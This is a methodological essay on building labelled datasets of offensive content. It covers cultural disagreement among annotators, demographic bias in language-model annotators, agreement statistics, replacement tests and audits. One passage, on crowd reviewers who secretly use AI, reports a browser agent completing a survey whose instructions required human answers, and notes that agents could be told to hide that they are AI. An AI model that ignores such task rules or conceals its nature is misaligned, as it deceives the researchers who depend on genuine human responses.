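In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments. Each comment received at least three ratings from each of eight world regions. Many of the comments had divided earlier annotators, and 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion.

The regions disagreed most about the comments on social groups. In one, the commenter asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region called the comment offensive, while majorities in the other four regions, including Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, did not.

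One split like this is weak evidence, because the majority in each region may be only three people. If exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, chance alone would divide the regions four to four or five to three about 71% of the time. The pattern across all the comments is stronger evidence. In six of the eight regions, people agreed significantly more with others from their region than with people elsewhere, by 15% to 36%.

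Even so, Davani and colleagues found that agreement within each region was only 0.09 to 0.14, not far above chance. They chose divisive comments, which lowers these scores, but where a person lives is still a poor predictor of how they will label any one comment. Beck found that annotators' first language also affected their hate-speech labels.

### Whose judgements datasets and models match

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared existing labels with the judgements of 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries. The volunteers relabelled 300 examples from Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset, and 300 from Social Chemistry, which records how acceptable people find various actions. Santy and colleagues averaged each demographic group's labels for each example and correlated the averages with the original labels and with GPT-4's answers.

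| Volunteers | Dynahate's labels | GPT-4 on hate speech | GPT-4 on acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Black | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Latino | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Dynahate's labels match the judgments of people similar to its annotators, who were mostly young, white, British and native English speakers. GPT-4's answers on acceptability are skewed in a similar way, but its answers on hate speech matched those of white and Black volunteers about equally.

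The real gaps are probably smaller than those in the table. White volunteers gave 1,831 hate-speech labels, about six per example, while Black volunteers gave 287, less than one per example. An average of six labels is less noisy than a single label, so it usually correlates better with other measures. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if the two groups held identical views.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested for this problem. They had 23 open models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on a five-point scale, and compared each model's spread of probabilities over the five points with the spread of a group's ratings:

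similarity = 1 − distance / 4

The distance is the average number of points that ratings have to move to turn one spread into the other. In one of their examples, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so comparing averages would show no difference. Paired from lowest to highest, the ratings differ by 1, 1, 0 and 2 points, an average of 1, which gives a similarity of 0.75.

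Most of the models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. For instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one point. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the number of annotators, the gaps shrank but the order of the groups stayed the same. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

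Occhipinti and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model whose point of view to take, but for offensiveness the instruction often made the match worse. The table compares how far each group's actual ratings were from the overall average with how far the instruction moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change when models answered as this group |
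|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators and produced one for women that real annotators did not show. Telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered it by 0.087. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may do better, but size did not change the effect of the instruction among the tested models. For now, prompting a model to answer as a member of a group is a poor replacement for recruiting people from that group.

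Two other papers suggest that the problem varies with the material. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with ten demographic groups among D3CODE's annotators. The mismatches were largely stable across models and tasks, but on D3CODE's own comments, the groups closest to the model differed from one model to another.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) looked at the group a comment attacks instead of the group doing the rating. Models generally had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful when it targeted Jewish people. For comments about Black people, models that scored higher on an index of general ability tended to have a higher threshold than weaker models. If the discussion site switched to a stronger model halfway through its 10,000 messages, it could therefore miss more abuse of Black people even as its overall accuracy rose.

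### Why a fairness benchmark needed the community

Some datasets exist to record what a particular community has experienced. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo could do part of the work on two of them. The two datasets are benchmarks that measure language models' prejudice against LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people respectively. Each consists of pairs of sentences that apply a stereotype first to the community and then to another group, and tests whether a model assigns the first sentence a higher probability.

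The stereotypes came from surveys of the communities, which included 203 Jewish respondents. Annotators with relevant experience read the written answers and reduced each reported stereotype or harm to a short phrase. There was good reason to want a model to do this work. It is slow and distressing, since annotators spend hours reading about violence and hatred towards people like themselves.

The prompt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same answers and the number of phrases to find, a number that would not be available in practice. For the LGBTQ+ survey, researchers judged 38% of its phrases correct and another 22% correct apart from the grammar. In 31% of cases, the phrase described something the answer did not mention, and in 6% it meant the opposite of what the person had written. For the Jewish survey, nearly 20% of the phrases were invented and about 3% reversed the person's meaning.

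The reversals were most common for lesbians, at 29%. That percentage fits five phrases out of 17, so the exact rate means little. Several of the women had described being catcalled, and the model's sentences accused them of catcalling others.

The invented phrases would be harder for an outside reviewer to catch. Most repeated a few familiar stereotypes, such as promiscuity or greed, which look right in a benchmark about prejudice because they are real prejudices. A reviewer would have to check the survey answer to see that nobody had reported them.

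The errors also changed what the benchmarks measured. Felkner and colleagues scored 20 language models on the human and GPT versions of each benchmark. Scores on one version accounted for 73% of the variation in scores on the other for the Jewish benchmark, but only 14% for the LGBTQ+ benchmark.

Newer models would surely misread fewer answers, but reviewers from the community would still be needed. The dataset is valuable because its stereotypes come from people who have faced them, and someone who knows that experience is best placed to notice when a fluent phrase no longer conveys it.

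### Choosing the reviewers

The discussion site could send its 500 messages in Nigerian English to Nigerian reviewers, who are more likely to recognise an insult or a joke. Three blind labels for each message, at 15 seconds a label and $15 an hour, would cost about $94. Sap and colleagues similarly recommend including people who speak African American English when labelling posts written in it.

But matching by identity has limits. In the 15-post study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, and D3CODE shows how much people from one region disagree. One Nigerian reviewer can't represent Nigeria, so the site needs several reviewers and should check that they don't all share the same politics, age or city. It also shouldn't make members of a targeted group read all the abuse aimed at that group.

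The site must still decide whose offence counts. A joke about a religion may offend only its followers, and Davani and colleagues warn against treating one culture's labels as more correct than another's. The site can learn how followers react by recruiting them as reviewers, but whether to remove the joke is a policy decision.

The choice between experts and crowdworkers depends on whether the task has a right answer. Experts are worth paying for when finding that answer takes specialist knowledge, though not necessarily for every item. Beck reports that having non-experts settle a model's labels greatly reduced the work left for specialists, even for greenhouse gas figures. When the task is to judge offensiveness, a professional moderator may know the codebook better than a crowdworker but has no special authority on how a stranger will feel. Expert teams are also usually small, so views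 their members share can pass into the labels unnoticed.

### Keeping the votes and recording the voters

Majority-vote labels can leave out a minority's view even when the panel perfectly represents the site's users. Suppose a fifth of users belong to a group in which 70% find a message offensive, while 20% of the remaining users do. Overall, 30% of users find it offensive, so a large representative panel would almost always label it "not offensive" by majority vote. The dataset would not record that most of the smaller group disagreed.

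The site can calculate a majority label from the individual votes whenever it needs one, but it can't recover those votes if it stores only the majority. Santy and colleagues recommend sharing individual labels for this reason. Storing only the majority is simpler, because many classifiers expect one answer per item and a moderator has to remove a message or leave it up.

Developers can also train models on individual labels. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) includes classifiers trained on majority votes, others trained on each person's label, and others that also receive a description of the annotator. Individual labels are useful for this training only if reviewers give them before seeing any suggestion, because the annotators in the study by Francis and colleagues converged once they were correcting a model's labels.

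Votes are easier to interpret when the dataset records who cast them. The two datasets in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) record annotators' education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. After filtering, though, one has about four annotators per text and the other about six, which is too few to tell how a whole group reacted to most texts.

Teams often record the details about annotators that are easy to collect and leave out the ones that matter most. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, lists the ages, genders, ethnicities, first languages and jobs of its six annotators, all living in Germany. The researchers don't have the annotators' political leanings, which they acknowledge as a limitation because politics may affect how people read such comments. WANLI's reviewers all worked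 in the United States, which matters less for judging logic than it would for judging manners.

A short questionnaire is enough to ask reviewers about their beliefs. Sap and colleagues used one question per attitude in their second study. Privacy is a stronger objection than length, since a published profile could identify someone on a team of six. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, and set no quota for non-binary people because collecting that information is unsafe in many countries. A site can publish totals for the whole panel and keep individual records private.

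### Telling disagreement from error

Keeping every vote also keeps the mistakes. A reviewer may misread a message, click the wrong button or stop paying attention, and treating the resulting label as a perspective does not make it useful. Beck distinguishes objective tasks, which have a true label to find, from subjective ones, where the data should capture disagreement. The site's task is partly objective and partly subjective. A reviewer who flags harsh criticism of an idea breaks one of the codebook's rules, whatever their background, but where the codebook leaves room for judgement, two different labels can both be sound.

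Control questions catch the least attentive reviewers. Davani and colleagues mixed five obviously harmless comments into each person's 40 and excluded anyone who got one wrong. Someone who clicked "not offensive" every time would pass that test, so the site should include some obvious insults too.

A "don't understand" button lets annotators report confusion separately from opinion. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania used it for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. The higher rate is surprising for regions with so many native English speakers. People there may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some confused answers from elsewhere are still in the data as ordinary ratings.

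The site could also have each reviewer relabel 20 of their earlier messages after a week or two. Someone who changes eight of the labels is mostly adding noise, while someone who repeats an unpopular label probably means it. Reviewers' standards can also shift during a single session. Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to call statements hateful or offensive as they worked through a task, so the site should show each person the messages in a different random order.

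A reviewer who misunderstands a slang word will misunderstand it every time, so consistent labels don't prove that the reviewer has a real difference in perspective. When a message divides the panel, the most useful check is to ask reviewers for a short reason. "This word is a slur where I live" is evidence about the message, while "I thought he was talking to her" is a misreading that the reviewer can correct. It also helps to see who disagrees. If most of the Nigerian reviewers independently give the same minority label, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

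### Reviewers who secretly use a language model

All of these choices assume that the labels come from the people the site recruited. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, were among the first to test that assumption. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), the estimate was about 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. But workers who had been asked not to use a model also left out more of the essential keywords.

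Later estimates depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 and flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and some of those who admitted it may have been clicking at random, but the gap between the platforms is too large for random clicking to explain all of it.

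| Countermeasure | What Xu and Malkin found |
|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI (Prolific) | Flagged participants fell from 4 of 50 to none, which could be chance |
| Disabling copy and paste (Mechanical Turk) | At least 27.5% may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave very poor answers |
| Asking afterwards whether they used AI | Nobody on Prolific said yes; 38.8% did on Mechanical Turk |
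| A simple reading question | 67.4% of flagged people answered correctly, against 90.9% of the others |

Speed was a poor clue. The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed model use, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign of it. About 57% of the 44 removed the suspect answers, while 14% kept them without special treatment.

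Software agents that operate a web browser may soon make copying and pasting irrelevant. When Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026, Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. When the survey's instructions called for human answers only, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity completed it in 7 of 30. Claude's typing produced no keyboard or paste events, so the usual checks would miss it, although the missing events are a clue. The agents usually disclosed that they were AI when the survey included a question about it, but a dishonest worker could tell them not to.

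Nearly all of this evidence concerns written answers, so the rates above can't be applied directly to labelling. A reviewer choosing between "offensive" and "not offensive" doesn't paste in any text, so secret use of a language model could be harder to detect, but it would also save less effort.

Even if only a moderate share of reviewers secretly asked a model, the labels would get much worse. Suppose an honest reviewer catches 70% of a certain kind of insult that the site's model misses, so a majority vote of three catches 78%. If 30% of reviewers secretly ask a model that also misses these insults, the majority vote catches just under half. The site would also lose the differences between reviewers that it recruited for, because a Nigerian reviewer who copies a model's answer contributes the model's view of Nigerian English.

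The site can ask reviewers not to use AI, then ask at the end whether they did, with no effect on their pay. It can also record when someone copies a message, provided it tells reviewers that it does this. Another check is to include messages that popular models are known to mislabel and people usually label correctly. A reviewer who works without seeing a model's label but repeats the models' mistakes on most of these messages is probably using one.

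## Measuring agreement and the errors that remain after checking

Teams usually report the quality of their labels as an agreement score, which shows how often reviewers gave the same label. The score is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because reviewers can agree on a wrong label or disagree about a message that has no right label. To estimate how many labels are wrong, someone has to relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels.

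### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two reviewers who never read the messages will still agree sometimes. If each marks a random 90% of them "not offensive", their labels match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before.

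Suppose two of the discussion site's reviewers label the same 200 messages blind.

| | Reviewer B: offensive | Reviewer B: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: offensive | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Reviewer A: not offensive | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 170 of 200 messages, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.85. Reviewer A calls 30% of the messages offensive and reviewer B 25%. By chance, both would say "offensive" 7.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.25) and "not offensive" 52.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.75), so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.625.

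Kappa is most useful when one label is rare. If each reviewer marks only seven of the 200 messages as offensive, and they have only two of those in common, they agree on 95% of the messages but their kappa is 0.26. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports that three models had a high percentage agreement but a low kappa because they nearly always answered "false", a case like that of the sarcastic Bengali comments. The paper cites 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement, but this is a convention and does not indicate how many errors a project can tolerate.

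Cohen's kappa only works for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of them, including cases where each has labelled only some of the items, and it can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels picked at random from the whole dataset. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, switched from kappa to alpha when they combined four scores per item on an ordered scale. With two reviewers and two labels, there is little difference between kappa and alpha, and both are 0.625 for the 200 messages above.

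### How shared suggestions raise kappa

Neither measure shows whether reviewers reached the same label independently. To see how much a shared suggestion could matter, suppose the two labels are equally common in everyone's answers, including the model's. Chance agreement is then 0.5 and kappa simplifies to 2p_o − 1, so two answers match with probability (1 + κ)/2.

Now suppose each reviewer copies the model's suggestion with probability c and otherwise judges the message independently. Let k be the kappa between two reviewers who both judge independently, and let s be the kappa between one of these reviewers and the model.

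| What the two reviewers do | Probability | Chance that their labels match |
|---|---|---|
| Both copy | c² | 1 |
| One copies, the other judges alone | 2c(1 − c) | (1 + s)/2 |
| Both judge alone | (1 − c)² | (1 + k)/2 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives p_o. The three probabilities add up to 1, so doubling p_o and subtracting 1 leaves:

κ = c² + 2c(1 − c)s + (1 − c)²k

If the reviewers know nothing about the task, k and s are both 0, and only c² remains. The next table compares these reviewers with reviewers who have some skill.

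| How often each reviewer copies | Kappa when k = s = 0 | Kappa when k = s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Two reviewers who know nothing but copy the model's suggestions 80% of the time reach a kappa of 0.64 with each other, which passes the usual threshold. The model's kappa with each reviewer is c + (1 − c)s, where c is the share of suggestions copied and s is the kappa when the reviewer doesn't copy. Here s is zero, so the model scores 0.80, even if its suggestions are random.

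Occasional copying barely affects the score. But real reviewers probably copy more on messages they are unsure about, where they would otherwise disagree, so the formula could underestimate the inflation.

A team with some blind labels can estimate how much its reviewers copy. When k and s are equal, the formula rearranges to c² = (κ − k)/(1 − k). If kappa is 0.30 on blind labels and 0.55 on assisted ones, c is about 0.6. This is an upper estimate, because some of the rise may come from suggestions that reminded reviewers of something they had missed, as may have happened in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Either way, the blind figure is the one to report as evidence that people understand the task the same way.

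### What low agreement can mean

WANLI's crowdworkers agreed with a kappa of 0.60 on the pairs that both workers left unedited. They saw no suggested labels, so copying suggestions can't have inflated this score. Given how common each label was, a kappa of 0.60 implies that the two workers disagreed on the label for roughly a quarter of those pairs.

Disagreements between two annotators are usually settled by collecting a third label. To test whether this would help, Liu and colleagues drew 80 disputed pairs at random, and two of the researchers labeled each pair. They agreed on only 49%, about the same as if they had tossed a coin between the two disputed labels. In 12% of cases, the two original annotators and the two researchers used all three possible labels between them.

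Many of these pairs have no single right answer. In one pair, the premise is that violent crime in the United States has fallen by "almost half" since 1991, and the hypothesis is that it has not fallen by half. The pair is an entailment if "almost half" means less than half, and a contradiction if it means roughly half. Liu and colleagues therefore picked one of the two labels at random instead of paying for a third.

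That is a reasonable way to make training data, but it makes test scores harder to interpret. If both labels are defensible for a quarter of the pairs in a test set, a model that always gives a defensible answer will still be marked wrong on about 12% of the pairs by chance.

Low agreement can also point to a gap in the codebook. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on evaluative language, among people or models, was too low to train a classifier on their labels. The paper traces part of the problem to guidelines that didn't specify whether to count implied opinions as well as explicit ones. Annotators had also labelled whole sentences, so nobody could tell which words they were reacting to. The paper recommends having annotators mark the expression behind each label, and the discussion site could do the same with insults.

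The form of the question also affects which items annotators disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people from a graduate course judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies, with two people assigned to each pair. The annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5, and at a different time chose the better reply and stated how much better it was. Agreement was similar in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43, but only about a quarter of the items that caused serious disagreement in one format also did so in the other. The annotators weren't very consistent with themselves either, with a kappa of 0.54 between each person's answers in the two formats.

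Such results make it risky to remove "ambiguous" items based on one round of labels. Removing disputed items also raises the agreement score without any label changing. When Dsouza and Kovatchev left out the items with the largest disagreements, kappa for the ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.70. A team that discards disputed messages should report the agreement measured before discarding them, and should remember that some of the disputes may be legitimate differences between groups.

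### Whether a model is as reliable as another annotator

Teams often justify using a model to label data by comparing two agreement scores. They argue that the model can replace a person if people agree with it as much as they agree with each other.

Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, make this argument for a dataset of British car adverts. Annotators saw a phrase from an advert, such as "cruise control", and chose the matching features from a list of about 16 in that car's catalogue. Gemini 3.6 Flash did the same task.

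| | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, with 95% interval | 0.641 (0.549 to 0.725) | 0.682 (0.653 to 0.708) |
| Identical choices | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Tasks compared | 108 | 1,301 |

Ventirozos and colleagues claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator. The two kappas come from different sets of tasks, and if the 108 tasks that two people both annotated were harder than the rest, the comparison favours the model. The team also developed the model's prompt on the same 1,301 tasks, so the model's score is probably a little higher than it would be on new tasks.

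A bigger problem is that the model's later work was harder than its test. It labelled 9,627 phrases whose matches nobody had checked, choosing from an average of 93 features instead of about 16 in the test. Ventirozos and colleagues had two other models judge 1,445 of the resulting links. Claude Fable 5.2 rejected 1.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra rejected 2.3%. These results are encouraging about the links the model made, but the check didn't look for features it had missed.

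Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a formal test, which needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. Let A be the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as the person does, and B the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model wins against that person if a significance test supports:

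A > B − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose A is 85% and B is 88% for one of the site's crowdworkers. The model is slightly worse but well within the 10-point allowance. With 100 messages, this result could still be luck (p is about 0.09), while with 300 it would be convincing (p is about 0.01). The allowance also means that a model can be clearly worse than an expert and still pass, which may be reasonable for training data but is less so for gold labels.

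Calderon and colleagues tried ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. Whether a model passed often depended on the exact question. For photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when labelling colour but struggled with shape, so a pass on one label is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing three human labels per item, replacing one with the model's, and recomputing Krippendorff's alpha. By default, a model passes if the swap raises disagreement, measured as 1 − α, by no more than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it may fall to 0.56 after the swap.

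They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. That rose to 95 with each model's best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. On a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90, replacing one human label with even the best model's label lowered alpha to 0.61.

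One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, also had gold labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person on these photographs passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they were on 94% of the photographs. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

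Results also vary by task in other comparisons. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling for 14 published studies and found that agreement between models and people mostly rose and fell with agreement among people. In the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, average agreement among people was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, agreement among people was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. But *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on most measures, people agreed with each other about translation errors significantly more than models agreed with them.

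### Agreeing on the same mistake

People can agree with a model more than with each other simply because the model makes fewer random errors. If each person labels about 80% of messages correctly, the labels are balanced and the mistakes are independent, two people have a kappa of 0.36. Under the same assumptions, a model that is right 95% of the time has a kappa of 0.54 with each person.

But a worse model can produce the same pattern. Suppose 2,000 of the site's 10,000 messages contain slang that each reviewer misreads 70% of the time and the model always misreads. The reviewers and the model all get the other 8,000 right.

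| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 86% |
| Accuracy of the model | 80% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 91.6% |
| Agreement between a reviewer and the model | 94% |

The model is less accurate than any of the reviewers, yet it agrees with them more than they agree with each other. A replacement test would favour it for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, a model gets the best possible score by always predicting the annotators' majority vote, even when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people.

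Changing the panel can expose some of these errors. Omar and colleagues ran their test on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, first with all annotators together and then separately for 13 demographic groups. Four models passed the overall test with their best prompts, but three failed the separate test for Latinx annotators. On the discussion site, reviewers who know the slang would disagree with both the model and the original panel.

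Agreement between several models is even weaker evidence. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models tended to agree with each other more than people did, and suggest that this may reflect shared bias and a lack of diversity. But models don't always agree more than people do. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared seven models on six features of ethnographic texts, and for every feature the models agreed with each other less than the human coders did. One small Llama model contributed to the lower agreement by marking the features as present in nearly every text.

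### Auditing the finished dataset

An audit estimates the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, whatever mix of people and models produced them. The discussion site could do it in four steps:

1. Finish the dataset, then draw messages at random from all of it, including those that no person has checked.
2. Have people who haven't worked on those messages label them without seeing the existing labels.
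3. Where the new label differs from the old one, have another person choose between them without knowing which is which.
4. Count the old labels that turn out to be wrong, and calculate a confidence interval.

At the earlier rate of 15 seconds per blind label and $15 an hour, the first round of labels for 400 messages would cost $25. Suppose the audit finds 20 errors, so the estimated error rate p is 5%. With n items in the sample, an approximate 95% interval is:

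p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 5% plus or minus 2.1 points, so the full dataset probably has between about 290 and 710 wrong labels. Correcting the 20 errors would still leave around 480. If that is too many, the site has to look at the kinds of error the audit found and check more of the messages likely to contain them.

The formula breaks down when an audit finds no errors, because it gives an interval of 0% plus or minus nothing. The site can instead find the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. For 300 messages, it solves:

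(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is p = 1%, so a sample of 300 with no errors is compatible with as many as 100 wrong labels in the dataset. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer without solving the equation.

A random sample also contains few items from small groups. Of 400 messages, only about 20 would be in Nigerian English, and finding no errors among 20 would still be compatible with an error rate of 14%. The site could draw 200 messages from the 500 in Nigerian English and 300 from the other 9,500. If it found 40 errors in the Nigerian sample (20%) and six in the other (2%), it would have to weight each rate by the size of its group:

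(500 × 20% + 9,500 × 2%) / 10,000 = 2.9%

Simply dividing 46 errors by 500 messages would give 9.2%, more than three times too high.

The third step of the audit matters because the new labels contain mistakes too. If 5% of the old labels are wrong and the person relabelling them is independently wrong 4% of the time, the two labels differ on 8.6% of messages. Without someone to settle these differences, the site would report nearly twice the true error rate. Even with that step, the audit misses errors where both labels are wrong in the same way. These would affect only 0.2% of messages if the mistakes were independent, but far more if the new reviewers misread the same slang as the old ones.

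Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, describe an audit of a dataset of 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers, each labelled by how well the paper supports it. Two models proposed the labels, and a person settled the cases where they differed. For the audit, two annotators independently labelled 300 of the claims, with a kappa of about 0.96, and resolved their few disagreements by discussion. The dataset's labels matched the annotators' 90.3% of the time, and only 1% were outright reversals. If the 300 claims are representative, between about 6% and 13% of the dataset's labels are wrong.

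The same dataset includes a "high agreement" subset of 175 claims, for which labels based on the authors' replies matched labels based on the paper. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues warn that this match isn't the same as agreement between annotators, because the same two models proposed both sets of labels. It would be hard to tell how much to trust the match without the 300 human-labelled claims.

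### Using a small human sample to correct an estimate

An audit sample can also improve statistics that a team calculates from the model's labels. Suppose the team wants to know what share of the site's 10,000 messages are offensive. The model labels 1,500 of them offensive, or 15%. This figure has no sampling error, since it covers every message, but it could still be several points too low if the model misses more offensive messages than it wrongly flags.

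The site has people label a random 400 messages blind and compares the results with the model's labels for the same messages.

| | Model: offensive | Model: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: offensive | 50 | 22 | 72 |
| People: not offensive | 6 | 322 | 328 |
| Total | 56 | 344 | 400 |

In the sample, people call 18% of the messages offensive and the model 14%, so the model's share is 4 points too low. Adding the difference to the model's figure for the whole dataset gives the corrected estimate:

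15% + (18% − 14%) = 19%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Its precision depends on how much the human and model labels differ, because that difference is the only part the site has to estimate from a sample. Here the corrected estimate is 19%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 18% plus or minus 3.8 points. The site would need about 860 human labels to get the same precision without the model.

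The method does not help if the model is bad. If the two sets of labels differed on 30% of messages instead of 7%, the corrected estimate would have an interval of more than 5 points either way, and the site would do better to ignore the model. The method also needs a random sample. If people had labelled only the messages with the model's lowest confidence scores, the 4-point difference would apply only to those messages, unless the calculation accounted for how the site chose them.

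Also, only the estimate improves. The model's wrong labels stay in the dataset, and a classifier trained on it will still learn from them.

### When accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

Correction is most needed when a team compares groups, because a small difference in error rates can look like a real difference between people. Suppose 10% of messages in both Indian and Nigerian English are offensive. The model catches 90% of the offensive messages in each group, but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless Indian messages and 8% of the harmless Nigerian ones. Its overall accuracy is about 94%. Among 500 messages from each group, it would flag about 54 Indian messages and 81 Nigerian ones. That difference is statistically significant (p is about 0.01), even though both groups send offensive messages at the same rate. Labelling more messages with the same model would make the false result look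 more certain.

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often labels produced by models lead to wrong conclusions. The researchers had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from 21 datasets, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if the two tests differed on whether there was a significant difference or on its direction.

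The error rate was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, which was only slightly better than the 53% for completely random labels. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where human labels showed a difference and hypotheses where they showed none. Where human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels falsely showed one 26% of the time. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

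Good agreement did little to prevent wrong conclusions. One task had an F1 of 96% and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Human agreement on a task did not predict this risk, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions.

The exact rates are uncertain. Many of the errors occurred close to the threshold for significance, where a second set of human labels might also have changed the result. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and stronger ones should do better, although the gains from larger models were already shrinking. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact rate, because even a very accurate model can make most of its few mistakes in one group.

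When the researchers used 100 human labels and ignored the model's, they found false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. The lower rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because random labels produced false differences only about 8% of the time. A small or noisy sample rarely shows a significant difference of any kind, so it also misses most of the real ones. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate fell to about 20%, better than any method that used a model.

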